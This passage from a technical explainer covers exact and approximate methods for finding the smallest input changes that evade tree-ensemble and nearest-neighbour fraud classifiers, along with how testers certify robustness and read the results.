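Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program minimises a linear formula under linear constraints, and some of its variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers exist for these programs, so the tester only has to describe the forest to one. The description uses these variables:

- Each distinct split has a predicate variable p, which is 1 if the altered record satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. Trees that share a rule share the variable.
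- Each leaf has a leaf variable, which is 1 if the altered record ends up there and 0 otherwise.
- For ℓ∞, one more variable, b, stands for the largest change to any feature.

The constraints make the variables describe a possible record. Splits on the same feature must agree, so a record with feature 1 at or below 0.60 must also count as being at or below 0.65. The leaf variables of each tree must sum to 1, so that exactly one leaf is active. At every split, a further pair of constraints ties the leaves to the rule:

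sum of leaf variables on the "yes" side ≤ p ≤ 1 − sum of leaf variables on the "no" side

If p is 1, every leaf on the "no" side must be 0, and if p is 0, every leaf on the "yes" side must be 0. The vote constraint requires the new output to be on the other side of the threshold. For a forest that averages probabilities, the probabilities in the active leaves must sum to at most the number of trees times the operating threshold.

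The example forest is small enough to write out. Let u be 1 if feature 1 is at most 0.60, v be 1 if feature 1 is at most 0.65, and w be 1 if feature 2 is at most 0.65. Each tree has only one split, so these three variables also identify the active leaves. The program is to minimise b subject to:

- u ≤ v (the two splits on feature 1 agree)
- u + v + w ≥ 2 (at least two trees vote "legitimate")
- 0.10v + 0.05u ≤ b (the change to feature 1)
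- 0.15w ≤ b (the change to feature 2)

The smallest possible b is 0.15, as in the table. Minimising v + w instead gives the ℓ0 answer, which is 1.

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) notes that the solver can minimise any linear objective, so a tester could use the payment threat model's dollar prices for a new device, email address and card. A constraint can keep exactly one column of a categorical field active. Rules that multiply two changeable fields, such as total bytes = packets × mean packet size, are not linear and need an approximation or another kind of solver.

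A solver typically starts by letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but underestimates the change an attacker needs. It then splits the problem into cases by fixing a variable at 0 or 1, and drops any case that cannot beat the best attack found so far. The fractional answer is a poor substitute for the full search. On boosted trees for a breast cancer dataset, Chen and colleagues found that it gave an average distance of 0.064, while the true average was 0.210.

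Kantchelian and colleagues tried their attack on classifiers that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. A random forest of 80 trees misclassified only 0.20% of test images. But on 100 images that all seven models classified correctly, the forest and a boosted ensemble were the easiest to fool, however the size of the change was measured. An accurate forest can therefore still be fragile, though the ranking of the models may not carry over to tabular data, because pixels can vary independently, unlike most fields of a payment.

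Other exact methods minimise only the number of changed features. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) converts the forest into a logical circuit and finds every way to flip a decision with the fewest feature changes. An analyst could use this list to see which fields a fraudster is likely to try first.

### Lower bounds from overlapping boxes

A tester often needs to know only whether any change within a fixed budget fools the model. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that this question is potentially much easier than finding the minimum change. A quick way to answer it is to check each tree separately. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.12, the attacker in the example can lower feature 1 to 0.63 and feature 2 to 0.68. Only tree A can flip, so the forest is safe at that budget.

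This shortcut can overestimate how many trees an attacker can fool, because attacks on different trees may be incompatible. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that split the same feature at 10, 12 and 17. The record has the value 11, and the attacker can move it by 2. Moving it down to 10 fools the first tree and moving it past 12 fools the second, but no single value does both. Checking the trees separately would count two flipped votes, but the attacker can flip only one at a time.

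Chen and colleagues account for such conflicts with a graph. Each node is a leaf that the attacker can reach within the budget, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. A possible outcome is a clique, meaning a set of leaves in which every pair is joined, with one leaf from each tree. Checking pairs is enough because boxes, unlike circles, always share a common point if every two of them overlap.

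Finding every clique would again take too long for a large forest, so the algorithm merges the trees in small groups, such as pairs, and keeps only the combinations whose boxes overlap. It then adds up the effects of the most damaging combination from each group, ignoring conflicts between groups. The sum may overstate what the attacker can achieve but never understates it, so if it does not change the prediction, the record has a certificate. Merging the groups again tightens the limit, and merging everything gives the exact answer. To find the largest budget it can certify, the program repeats the test with ten budgets, halving the range each time.

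For boosted trees on nine datasets, the average lower bound was between 66% and 100% of the exact minimum. The speedup ranged from 3.4 times on a small diabetes dataset to about 3,200 times on HIGGS, a large set of simulated particle collisions, where the exact solver took 68 minutes per record and the bound took 1.3 seconds. Chen and colleagues do not report the same comparison for random forests.

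Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, criticise this method because each round of merging is much harder than the last, so it often stalls after a few rounds, and because it produces an adversarial record only if it runs to completion. Their alternative, Veritas, chooses one leaf per tree in sequence. It always extends the partial combination with the highest estimate, which is the score so far plus the most that the remaining trees could add given the leaves already chosen. The highest estimate at any moment is an upper limit on the score an attacker can reach. A variant that gives less weight to the remaining trees reaches complete combinations sooner, and each of these is a working attack if its score crosses the threshold. Veritas also applies constraints during the search instead of discarding invalid records at the end, which avoids the problem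 that late filtering caused in the Lending Club tests.

*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) speeds up the testing of many records by restricting Veritas to a small set of relevant features. On boosted trees for ten datasets, the restricted search was 1.6 to 19.9 times faster but missed 1.4% to 11.8% of the attacks, so its failure to find an attack does not prove that none exists. Running the full search whenever the restricted one found nothing avoided these misses and was still 1.4 to 3.8 times faster than using the full search throughout.

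Calzavara and colleagues restrict the forest to make the search easier. When two trees split on the same feature, their thresholds must be more than twice the budget apart, a condition they call large spread. No feature can then cross thresholds in two trees, so attacks on different trees use different features and can be combined without conflict. The verifier can find the smallest attack on each tree, sort these attacks by size and combine them, smallest first, until the majority vote flips. Sorting is fast, so checking even a large forest takes seconds. The condition is strict, though. In the two-feature example, the thresholds of trees A and C are only 0.05 apart, so the forest qualifies only for budgets below 0.025.

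*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees and confirms that checking ordinary ensembles does not scale to large models. Faster search has not solved this problem, so a bank that needs a certificate for every record may have to accept a restricted forest.

### LT-Attack: moving one leaf at a time

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) presents LT-Attack, which looks for a small change without proving that it is the smallest. LT-Attack describes a record by its leaf tuple, the list of leaves the record reaches, one per tree. The search starts from a record that already fools the forest. At each step, it considers the tuples that differ in one leaf, keeps those that are possible and still fool the forest, and moves to the one whose box is closest to the original record. It stops when no such move brings it closer.

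Suppose the search in the example starts where both features are low enough for all three trees to vote "legitimate". The point in that region nearest to the original input is (0.60, 0.65), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.21. Changing tree B's leaf lets feature 2 return to 0.80, which reduces the distance to 0.15. Tree B votes for fraud again, but trees A and C outvote it, and the search stops at the true minimum.

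A different start can lead to a worse answer. If feature 1 is between 0.60 and 0.65 and feature 2 is at most 0.65, the distance is 0.18. Every single-leaf change from there either increases the distance or makes the forest flag the record. Reaching the optimum requires changing two leaves at once, so the search is stuck. LT-Attack therefore starts from 20 random points and makes small random jumps when it can no longer improve. In ℓ∞, all three legitimate regions are 0.15 away, and the program uses ℓ2 to break such ties.

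Zhang and colleagues compared LT-Attack with the exact solver on random forests, using 100 test records per dataset and features scaled to between 0 and 1. The results for the six datasets that do not consist of images were:

| Dataset | Trees | Average ℓ∞ change, LT-Attack | Average ℓ∞ change, exact | Exact time per record | LT-Attack's speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 4 | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.008 s | 8 times |
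| diabetes | 25 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 0.054 s | 27 times |
| ijcnn | 100 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.34 s | 113 times |
| webspam | 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2.6 s | 114 times |
| covtype | 160 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 72 s | 1,951 times |
| HIGGS | 300 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 21 s | 1,900 times |

LT-Attack came within 17% of the exact average on every dataset, and the largest gap, on HIGGS, is partly due to rounding. Weaker attacks can greatly overstate robustness. Cube, a random search designed for tree ensembles, found an average change of 0.797 on breast-cancer, which makes the forest look more than twice as robust as it is.

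For the bank whose payments run from €1 to €1,000, a change of 0.332 after min-max scaling is about €332, 0.048 is about €48 and 0.006 is about €6. An attacker who could adjust every field by 0.6% of its range would therefore fool a forest like the HIGGS one on a typical record. For webspam, a dataset of web pages, 0.2% would be enough.

These numbers give reason for concern about the forests, but they do not measure the risk of real fraud. The attacks could change every feature in either direction, whereas a real attacker may control only a few. An average can also hide records that are much easier or harder to disguise. If the data contain outliers, scaling may account for some of the small values. The forests were trained in the standard way, and some other training methods increase the distances.

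Even the slowest of these forests took little more than a minute per record to solve exactly, while boosted trees on covtype and HIGGS took about 10 and 52 minutes. But the forests' trees were at most eight splits deep, and a forest whose trees grow until every leaf is pure could be much slower.

### What averaging over trees buys

Under majority voting, fooling a forest takes at least as large a change as flipping the easiest of the trees that vote for fraud, and usually a larger one. If these trees are sorted by the smallest change that flips each one, and the attacker needs m of them, the change must be at least as large as the m-th value. In the example, the values are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15 and the attacker needs two trees, so the forest's minimum is at least 0.15, which is also its actual value. When attacks on different trees conflict, as in the example with thresholds at 10 and 12, the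 forest's minimum is larger than this bound.

The size of this benefit depends on the vote margin. If a tie counts as legitimate, an attacker must flip 45 trees to hide a fraud that 95 of 100 trees flag, but only two to hide one that 52 flag. The benefit also depends on the norm used to measure the attacker's changes. In ℓ∞, attacking several trees through different features takes a change no larger than the largest one needed for any of those trees. In ℓ2, the change to each feature adds to the total, so spreading the trees over different features protects the forest more.

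Averaging the trees' probabilities gives a weaker guarantee than majority voting. Suppose three trees each give a fraud probability of 0.6. Reducing one of these probabilities to 0 lowers the average to 0.4, below a cut-off of 0.5, so the fraud goes undetected even though the other two trees still predict it.

There is some evidence that diversity among trees limits how well an attack on one works on the others. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studied large sets of trees with nearly the best possible performance. The experimenters listed all the changes that fooled the best tree and tried them on the others. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's made fewer errors on the altered records. But these attacks targeted one tree, while someone attacking a forest would look for changes that fool many trees at once.

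Such changes are common when a few features dominate. Trees A and C both split on feature 1, at 0.65 and 0.60, so an attacker who flips tree A needs to go only 0.05 further to flip tree C. In the phishing tests described earlier, the edits were also concentrated on a few features.

Adding trees also puts more thresholds near every record. A hundred trees with 255 splits each have 25,500 splits. If these were spread evenly over 30 features that range from 0 to 1, the thresholds on each feature would be about 0.001 apart, so almost any change would cross some of them. Most crossings affect only one tree and may not change the forest's prediction, but a record with a narrow voting margin can be very close to a region where the prediction is different.

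The guarantee also doesn't cover a tree trained on its own, because the trees in a forest are trained differently and are often deeper. A small, well-pruned tree with wide boxes could be harder to fool than a forest trained on the same data, so the tester has to measure both.

### Glitches: predictions that flip and flip back

*Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, July 2025) describes a side effect of having so many thresholds. A glitch occurs when the output drops and then recovers, or rises and then falls back, as one feature increases over a short range. Formally, it consists of three inputs that differ only in that feature, where the output for the middle input is lower than for both of the others, or higher than for both. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two changes in output, from the first input to the middle one and from the middle one to the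 last, divided by the distance between the outer inputs.

One glitch appeared in a boosted model that estimates the probability that a breast tumour is malignant. The feature measures how many indentations the cell outlines have, and a higher value usually makes cancer more likely. With all the other features fixed, the model gave these probabilities:

| Mean concave points | Probability of malignancy |
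|---|---|
| 0.0507 | 0.80 |
| 0.0526 | 0.29 |
| 0.0539 | 0.71 |

Three oncologists independently confirmed that the dip was an anomaly. A similar dip in a fraud detector would leave a narrow range of amounts unflagged, with flagged amounts on both sides.

A glitch needs a split threshold on each side of the middle value. Chandra and colleagues state that the two thresholds come from different trees, but a single tree that splits twice on the same feature can oscillate too. This does not affect their main theoretical result, that deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete even if no tree is more than four splits deep. Their search tool extends the program of Kantchelian and colleagues by using three copies of its variables, one for each input.

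The tool found glitches in all 15 boosted models in the main experiment. The models had between 4 and 1,000 trees. A bankruptcy model with 200 trees had glitches in all 16 of its features. Searching for a model's largest glitch took under a second for some of the smallest models and reached the 5,000-second limit for five others. Near real test records, glitches were less common than ordinary sensitivity to small changes. Of 2,200 records sampled for one model with 60 trees, a small change could alter the prediction for 396, and 31 had a glitch nearby.

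Chandra and colleagues suspect that glitches arise where training data are scarce, but they have not tested this, and they did not examine random forests. Forests also add up many trees with scattered thresholds, so they seem likely to have glitches too, although averaging may make the jumps smaller.

Glitches matter to testers because some attacks can miss them. SimBA, one of the attacks in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tries only the two ends of each feature's permitted range, so it could miss a dip between them. This is one reason to follow it with an exact search. Searches that repeatedly halve the distance between a flagged record and an unflagged one find one boundary but may likewise miss a nearer one.

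### Choosing a method and reading a timeout

For a single tree, the leaf-box calculation is always the right choice. For a forest, it makes sense to try the faster methods first and keep the exact solver for records they leave undecided. If LT-Attack fools the forest within the budget, the record is vulnerable. If a lower bound on the smallest successful change exceeds the budget, the record is certified robust within that budget. A tester who needs the exact minimum can give the solver LT-Attack's answer as a starting point.

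Any attack or proof must use the same threat model as the solver. For example, if LT-Attack succeeds by changing an immutable field, the result does not count. But a certificate that covers changes to all features still holds when the attacker controls only some of them.

A solver can stop in several ways, and they mean different things:

| Solver's report | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
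| Optimal solution | The change is the smallest allowed one that works. |
| Infeasible | No allowed change works, so the record has a certificate. |
| Time limit, attack found | The attack works, but a smaller one may exist, down to the solver's lower bound. |
| Time limit, no attack found | The record is undecided, although any lower bound still holds. |

Timeouts are most likely on difficult models, so testers should not omit them without saying so. Kantchelian and colleagues trained one boosted ensemble to resist attacks, and their solver had not finished after a day. They then started the solver from the result of a faster attack and reported the smallest change it found within an hour. The size of that change is an upper bound on the true minimum, so it may overstate the model's robustness.

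With a fixed budget, the tester can report a range for recall under attack, the share of all frauds that the forest still detects after the attacker has altered them. Suppose a test set has 200 frauds. The forest misses 10 before any attack, and the solver finds a successful attack on 110, certifies 60 as robust and runs out of time on 20. Recall under attack is then between 30% and 40%, depending on how many of the 20 undecided frauds can evade detection. Counting the timeouts as robust would give 40%, and excluding them from the total would give 33%.

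An exact result also applies only to the records in the test. *Beyond Robustness*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, illustrates this with one small tree and two nearly identical test sets of ten records each. The tree's accuracy is 90% on both, but the share of records it classifies correctly under every allowed attack is 70% on one and 40% on the other, because more records in the second set lie near a threshold. The paper proposes a stricter measure, resilience, which also requires the prediction to withstand attacks on every point in a small neighbourhood of each test record. The tree's resilience is 40% on both sets. A test set may contain only a few dozen cases of a rare class such as fraud, so a tester who does not check the neighbourhood should at least repeat the measurement on a fresh sample.

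## Finding the smallest change that fools a nearest-neighbour classifier

A kNN classifier with equal votes also divides feature space into regions where its output is constant, so the attacker again looks for the nearest region of another class. These regions can have slanted sides, unlike leaf boxes, because every feature contributes to a distance. With k = 1 there is one region per training record, and a tester can find the smallest successful change exactly and quickly. With larger k the number of regions grows rapidly, and most methods give only an upper or a lower bound on the smallest change.

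### One neighbour: entering another record's cell

When k = 1, the attacker has to bring a fraud x closer to some legitimate training record than to every fraudulent one. Let δ be the change, x_j the legitimate record the attacker aims for, and x_i one of the stored frauds. The attack works if, for every i,

‖x + δ − x_j‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − x_i‖²

where the double bars mean straight-line length. Multiplying out puts ‖δ‖² on both sides, where it cancels, and leaves a condition that is linear in δ:

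(x_j − x_i) · δ ≥ (‖x − x_j‖² − ‖x − x_i‖²) / 2

The dot means multiplying the two vectors feature by feature and adding up the results. The condition describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary is the bisector of x_i and x_j, the set of points equally far from both. Each stored fraud contributes one half-space, and the attacker's altered input must lie in all of them.

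Minimising ½‖δ‖² under these conditions is a convex quadratic program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) solve one such program for each training record of another class and keep the smallest δ. This gives the exact minimum for 1-NN without the exponential search that makes large forests hard to check.

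In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker aims for the legitimate record at (0.50, 0.60). The altered record z = (z₁, z₂) must satisfy two conditions, one per stored fraud:

- 3z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2.6, to be closer to the target than to (0.80, 0.70)
- 2z₁ + 3z₂ ≤ 3.45, to be closer to the target than to (0.70, 0.90)

The original record (0.75, 0.80) gives 3.05 and 3.9, so it satisfies neither constraint. The nearest point that satisfies both is the corner where the two boundaries meet, at about (0.621, 0.736). This point is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.144 from the original record, and an arbitrarily small extra step breaks the tie.

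Moving the record in a straight line towards the target requires a slightly larger change, 0.152, to cross into the legitimate region. Some earlier attacks assumed that the smallest change always lies on such a line. Wang, Liu and colleagues show that these attacks can overstate the minimum by an arbitrarily large factor. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the straight-line attack found an average change of 1.851, while the true minimum averaged 1.491.

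For an ℓ∞ budget, the tester solves a linear program instead of a quadratic one. The classifier still chooses neighbours by straight-line distance, and only the way of measuring the size of the perturbation changes. In the example, lowering both features by 0.1125 is enough to fool the classifier.

The same calculation can handle many threat models. The tester can set δ to zero for immutable features, or restrict its sign for features that can only increase or only decrease. If the attacker controls only feature 2, the target requiring the smallest change becomes (0.60, 0.40), and lowering feature 2 by 0.283 succeeds. For categorical fields, the tester also has to fix each allowed combination of categories in turn and solve for the numeric features.

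The same kind of search can help explain decisions. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to a record that would alter its class.

### Skipping most of the targets

A bank with 100,000 stored payments, 170 of them fraudulent, would have 99,830 possible targets for each fraud it tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues use duality to avoid solving most of these programs. In a program's dual, each condition has a weight of zero or more. Any choice of weights gives a lower bound on the size of the change needed to reach the target, and the best choice gives the exact size.

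Putting weight on a single condition already gives a useful bound, the distance from x to one bisector:

(‖x − x_j‖² − ‖x − x_i‖²) / (2‖x_j − x_i‖)

If this is negative, x is already on the right side and the bound is zero. Since the attacker has to get past the bisectors of all the stored frauds, the largest of these distances is a lower bound for the target. The algorithm then works as follows:

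1. Sort the targets by their distance from x.
2. Solve the program for the nearest target, which gives a working attack.
3. Skip any later target whose lower bound exceeds the cost of the best attack so far.
4. Solve the program for each target that remains, and update the best attack whenever a cheaper one appears.

The distances for the example are:

| Legitimate target | To its bisector with (0.80, 0.70) | To its bisector with (0.70, 0.90) |
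|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.60) | 0.142 | 0.125 |
| (0.60, 0.40) | 0.236 | 0.167 |
| (0.30, 0.80) | 0.186 | 0.230 |
| (0.10, 0.60) | 0.318 | 0.335 |
| (0.40, 0.20) | 0.367 | 0.309 |
| (0.20, 0.30) | 0.374 | 0.346 |

Reaching the first target requires a change of 0.144. Every other row contains a distance of at least 0.230, so the other targets require larger changes and the tester solves only one program instead of six. Even without solving any program, the tester can use the table to certify that no change smaller than 0.142 fools the classifier, because the larger number in each row is at least 0.142.

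On MNIST, sorting and skipping cut the number of programs to solve per image from about 54,000 to an average of 2.53. Without sorting, the average was 25.5. Solving only the program for the nearest target gave an average change of 1.530, less than 3% above the exact value. The quick lower bound averaged 1.370, about 8% below the exact value. The algorithm may have to solve more programs on payment data where fraudulent and legitimate records overlap heavily, but its answer is still exact.

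### More neighbours mean far more cells

When k is greater than 1, the attacker has to change the majority among several neighbours. An order-k Voronoi cell is the region where a particular set of k training records is nearest. The vote is constant inside each cell, so the attacker could find the smallest change exactly by computing the distance to every cell with a different majority.

The number of possible cells makes this difficult. A dataset of n records contains "n choose k" sets of size k, and each set may have a cell with up to k(n − k) sides. For 1,000 stored payments, there could be up to 1,000 cells at k = 1, about 166 million at k = 3 and about 8 trillion at k = 5. Many sets have no cell, because no point in feature space has those records as its k nearest neighbours, but the attacker does not know in advance which sets to ignore. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and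 KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) describes the exact approach as intractable for k above 1.

In the two-feature example, the k = 3 case can still be solved by hand. The three nearest neighbours of x are the two frauds and the legitimate record at (0.50, 0.60). The attacker can change the result by moving x until a second legitimate record replaces one of the frauds among these neighbours. The shortest way to do this is to cross the bisector between the fraud at (0.70, 0.90) and the legitimate record at (0.60, 0.40), which is 0.167 from x. The altered record is then at about (0.717, 0.637), and the vote is two to one for "legitimate".

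The following table compares the smallest successful changes for all the classifiers in the example:

| What the attacker can change | Tree | Forest | 1-NN | 3-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features, ℓ2 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.167 |
| Both features, ℓ∞ | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.113 | 0.142 |
| Feature 1 only | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.190 |
| Feature 2 only | impossible | impossible | 0.283 | 0.170 |

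Raising k from 1 to 3 makes the classifier harder to fool for an attacker who can change both features, but easier for one who can change only one. If the attacker changes only feature 2, the record must move closer to a legitimate record than to either fraud to fool 1-NN. To fool 3-NN, two legitimate records need only be closer to it than the more distant fraud is, which takes a smaller change to feature 2. A larger k is therefore not always safer, and a tester needs to check it under the actual threat model.

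### Attacks that search only some of the cells

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) proposes a region-based attack that works for kNN, trees and forests. The exact version measures the distance to every region of another class. The approximate version takes a limited number of nearby training records of another class, finds the region that contains each one, and measures the distance only to those regions.

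This shortcut can miss the best cell. In the example at k = 3, the three stored records nearest to each of the six legitimate records, counting the record itself, are all legitimate, so the approximate attack only considers cells with a unanimous vote. The closest of these is 0.258 away, 55% farther than the true minimum of 0.167. The best cell has a two-to-one vote and contains no training record.

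*Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents GeoAdEx, which searches outwards from x instead. Crossing a side into a neighbouring cell always replaces exactly one of the k nearest records. GeoAdEx starts in the cell that contains x and puts that cell's sides in a queue, ordered by their distance from x. It repeatedly takes the nearest side from the queue, enters the cell behind it and adds that cell's sides. When the nearest side in the queue leads to a cell with a different majority class, the search has found the smallest change that fools the classifier.

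In the example, the nearest side of the starting cell is the one at 0.167, so the search ends immediately. If time runs out before a search finishes, the distance to the last side taken from the queue is a lower bound on the minimum, and the best attack found so far is an upper bound.

The exact version is too slow for most real datasets. The version that Sitawarin and colleagues tested looks for neighbouring cells only among a limited number of nearby records, so it may miss some cells and no longer provides the lower bound. Sitawarin and Wagner instead replace the vote with a differentiable approximation and follow its gradient. This is fast even for large k but offers no guarantee.

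The GeoAdEx experiments compared attacks by the average ℓ2 size of the changes each one found on 100 test records. Three of the datasets are ordinary tables: Australian (credit applications), Covtype (land cover) and Diabetes.

| Dataset | k | Yang and colleagues | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Sitawarin and Wagner | GeoAdEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 3 | 0.466 | 0.447 | 0.424 | 0.365 |
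| Australian | 7 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.511 | 0.513 |
| Covtype | 3 | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.193 | 0.145 |
| Covtype | 7 | 0.334 | 0.308 | 0.253 | 0.215 |
| Diabetes | 3 | 0.139 | 0.116 | 0.106 | 0.079 |
| Diabetes | 7 | 0.201 | 0.163 | 0.126 | 0.120 |

How robust a classifier appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. On Diabetes at k = 3, the classifier appears 77% more robust under the region-based attack than under GeoAdEx, and the smallest change that would fool it may be smaller than either attack found. GeoAdEx found the smallest average change on all seven datasets at k = 3 and k = 5, and on four of them at k = 7. Its advantage was largest where the classes overlapped, which is probably the usual situation in fraud data. However, it was sometimes about ten times slower than the second-best attack.

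The numbers rise with k under every attack, but this does not prove that larger k is more robust. The attacks give only upper bounds on the smallest change, and the number of cells they can miss also grows with k. Wang, Liu and colleagues computed both upper and lower bounds for a task with two kinds of digit. Between k = 1 and k = 9, the average change their attack found rose from 2.494 to 3.786, while the average lower bound fell slightly, from 2.268 to 2.183. The true average lies between these bounds, so it may be higher or lower at k = 9 than at k = 1.

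*AdvKnn* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) smooths the vote differently. It trains a small neural network to reproduce the proportions of the neighbours' classes, then attacks that network with the Fast Gradient Sign Method or a repeated version of it. On MNIST with k = 75, the single-step attack reduced kNN accuracy to 15.3%, compared with 44.5% without the network. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the repeated attack was more effective without the network, reducing accuracy to 5.8% rather than 7.5%.

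In these experiments, kNN compared features that an image-recognition network had extracted, so the results may not carry over to tabular data. An attacker could still use the method on payment records, because it requires only the training data and k. With any smoothing method, the tester has to run the altered record through the real classifier, because a record that fools the approximation may not fool the classifier itself.

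### Certificates for any k

The table of bisector distances also gives a lower bound for larger k. For k = 3, Wang, Liu and colleagues take the second-largest distance in each target's row, and then the second-smallest of those values, because the attacker needs two legitimate records among the three nearest and can leave one fraud there. With two frauds, the second-largest distance in a row is the smaller one. These distances are 0.125, 0.167, 0.186, 0.318, 0.309 and 0.346, so the bound is 0.167. Here it equals the true minimum, but in general it can be lower. For any odd k, the rule uses the (k + 1)/2-th largest distance in each row and then the (k + 1)/2-th smallest of those values, and it requires no quadratic programs.

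*Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors* (2023) and its extended version, *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (2024), instead use abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a calculation on whole ranges of values at once. The tester feeds in every record the attacker could produce and certifies the prediction if the analysis returns only one class. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a vulnerable record, but it may fail to certify a robust one.

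The simplest kind of range analysis fails this way in the example with k = 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.10. The legitimate record at (0.50, 0.60) cannot become the nearest, because the smallest successful change is 0.1125. The analysis cannot rule it out, however, because the altered record can be up to 0.25 from either fraud and as little as 0.18 from the legitimate record. These two distances come from different altered records, and the ranges do not keep track of this. The 2024 method can also use zonotopes, shapes that keep some of the relationships between features and so can give tighter answers.

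Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, close this gap with a method that is sound and complete, so it certifies all the robust records and no others. It divides up the attacker's region and builds a graph of which training records are closer than others to the perturbed record. It then traces the possible orders to find which sets of k neighbours, and therefore which majorities, the attacker can produce. They report that it certifies significantly more records than earlier methods and still scales to widely used datasets. A tester who needs certificates for k above 1 should probably use this method, with the bisector rule as a quick first check.

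### Why a small, fixed k stays fragile

More training data usually makes a classifier more accurate, but it can make kNN easier to fool. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, prove this for any fixed k. Let η(x) be the probability that a record at x is fraudulent. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The records follow a continuous distribution, so that there are no single points where many records pile up, and x lies where data occur.
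- η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1, so both classes occur around x.
- η changes continuously near x.

Under these conditions, the size of the smallest successful change at x shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

This happens because a dense dataset contains many small groups of neighbours, and some of them will have an unrepresentative majority by chance. Suppose that 90% of the records in some region are fraudulent. A group of three neighbours then has a legitimate majority with probability 2.8%. If the attacker can reach 100 separate groups, and they are roughly independent, the probability that at least one has a legitimate majority is about 94%. With groups of five, it is still about 58%. Adding data increases the number of groups the attacker can reach with the same small change.

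You can't detect this from accuracy. In the same region, 1-NN would classify about 82% of new records correctly, even though almost every new record would be close to a point that 1-NN classifies differently.

The second condition is essential. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also prove that kNN is robust well inside regions where only one class occurs. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) reaches a similar result for 1-NN when the label of every point is certain. Classes in fraud data rarely separate this cleanly, because fraudsters deliberately imitate ordinary customers. One response is to remove training records close to records of the other class, so that 1-NN works with separated data.

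The alternative is to let k grow with n, the number of training points. For accuracy alone, k only has to keep growing while becoming an ever smaller fraction of n. For robustness, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri prove that k of at least the order of √(dn log n) is sufficient, where d is the number of features. The vote shares are then close to the true class probabilities everywhere at once, and kNN becomes as robust as the Bayes optimal classifier, which always chooses the more probable class. They leave open whether k has to grow that fast, and they consider such values too high to use in practice.

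### When k is too large for the rare class

A more basic problem with such a large k in fraud detection is that the training data may contain too few frauds to win a vote. With 100,000 records and 30 features, √(dn log n) is about 5,900. The theorem does not fix the constant, but if it were 1, a record would need more than 2,900 fraudulent neighbours to be classified as fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, the training data contain only 170 frauds, so the classifier could never flag anything. At the same fraud rate, the dataset would need about 46 million records before frauds could form a majority, even if every fraud were among the neighbours.

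The two-feature example has this problem at k = 5, where its two frauds can never form a majority of the five neighbours. No attack can change the prediction for any record, and an exact certifier would correctly certify all of them at any budget. The classifier is right on six of the eight training records, but its recall is zero even without an attack.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri mention that only a constant classifier is robust at every point, and this classifier is constant. A robustness score therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many frauds the classifier flags on clean data. The problem is harder to notice in a larger dataset, which may contain hundreds of frauds overall but only one or two in any neighbourhood. A classifier with k = 5 then cannot detect frauds of a rare type, although 1-NN might.

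Lowering the operating threshold can help. Suppose the bank flags a record when at least two of its five nearest neighbours are fraudulent. The classifier now flags x, and the attacker needs an ℓ2 change of 0.313 to evade it, about twice as much as at k = 1 or k = 3. But the rule also wrongly flags the legitimate record at (0.50, 0.60), because its five nearest stored records, counting itself, include both frauds. Inverse-distance weighting also catches x at k = 5, but it makes the boundaries between predictions curved, so the half-space calculation no longer applies.

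### Random noise is a weak test

Testers sometimes measure robustness by adding random noise to records and counting how many predictions change, but this can greatly overstate robustness. In the example, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15 can always fool 1-NN. A random change of that size succeeds only if it points into a narrow wedge of directions, which happens about 4% of the time. A random change of the same size would fool the single tree about 27% of the time.

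The gap between random and adversarial changes widens as features are added, because a random change spreads over all of them. With 30 features, a random change typically moves a record towards any particular boundary by only about 18% of the change's length, whereas an attacker can direct the full length towards it.

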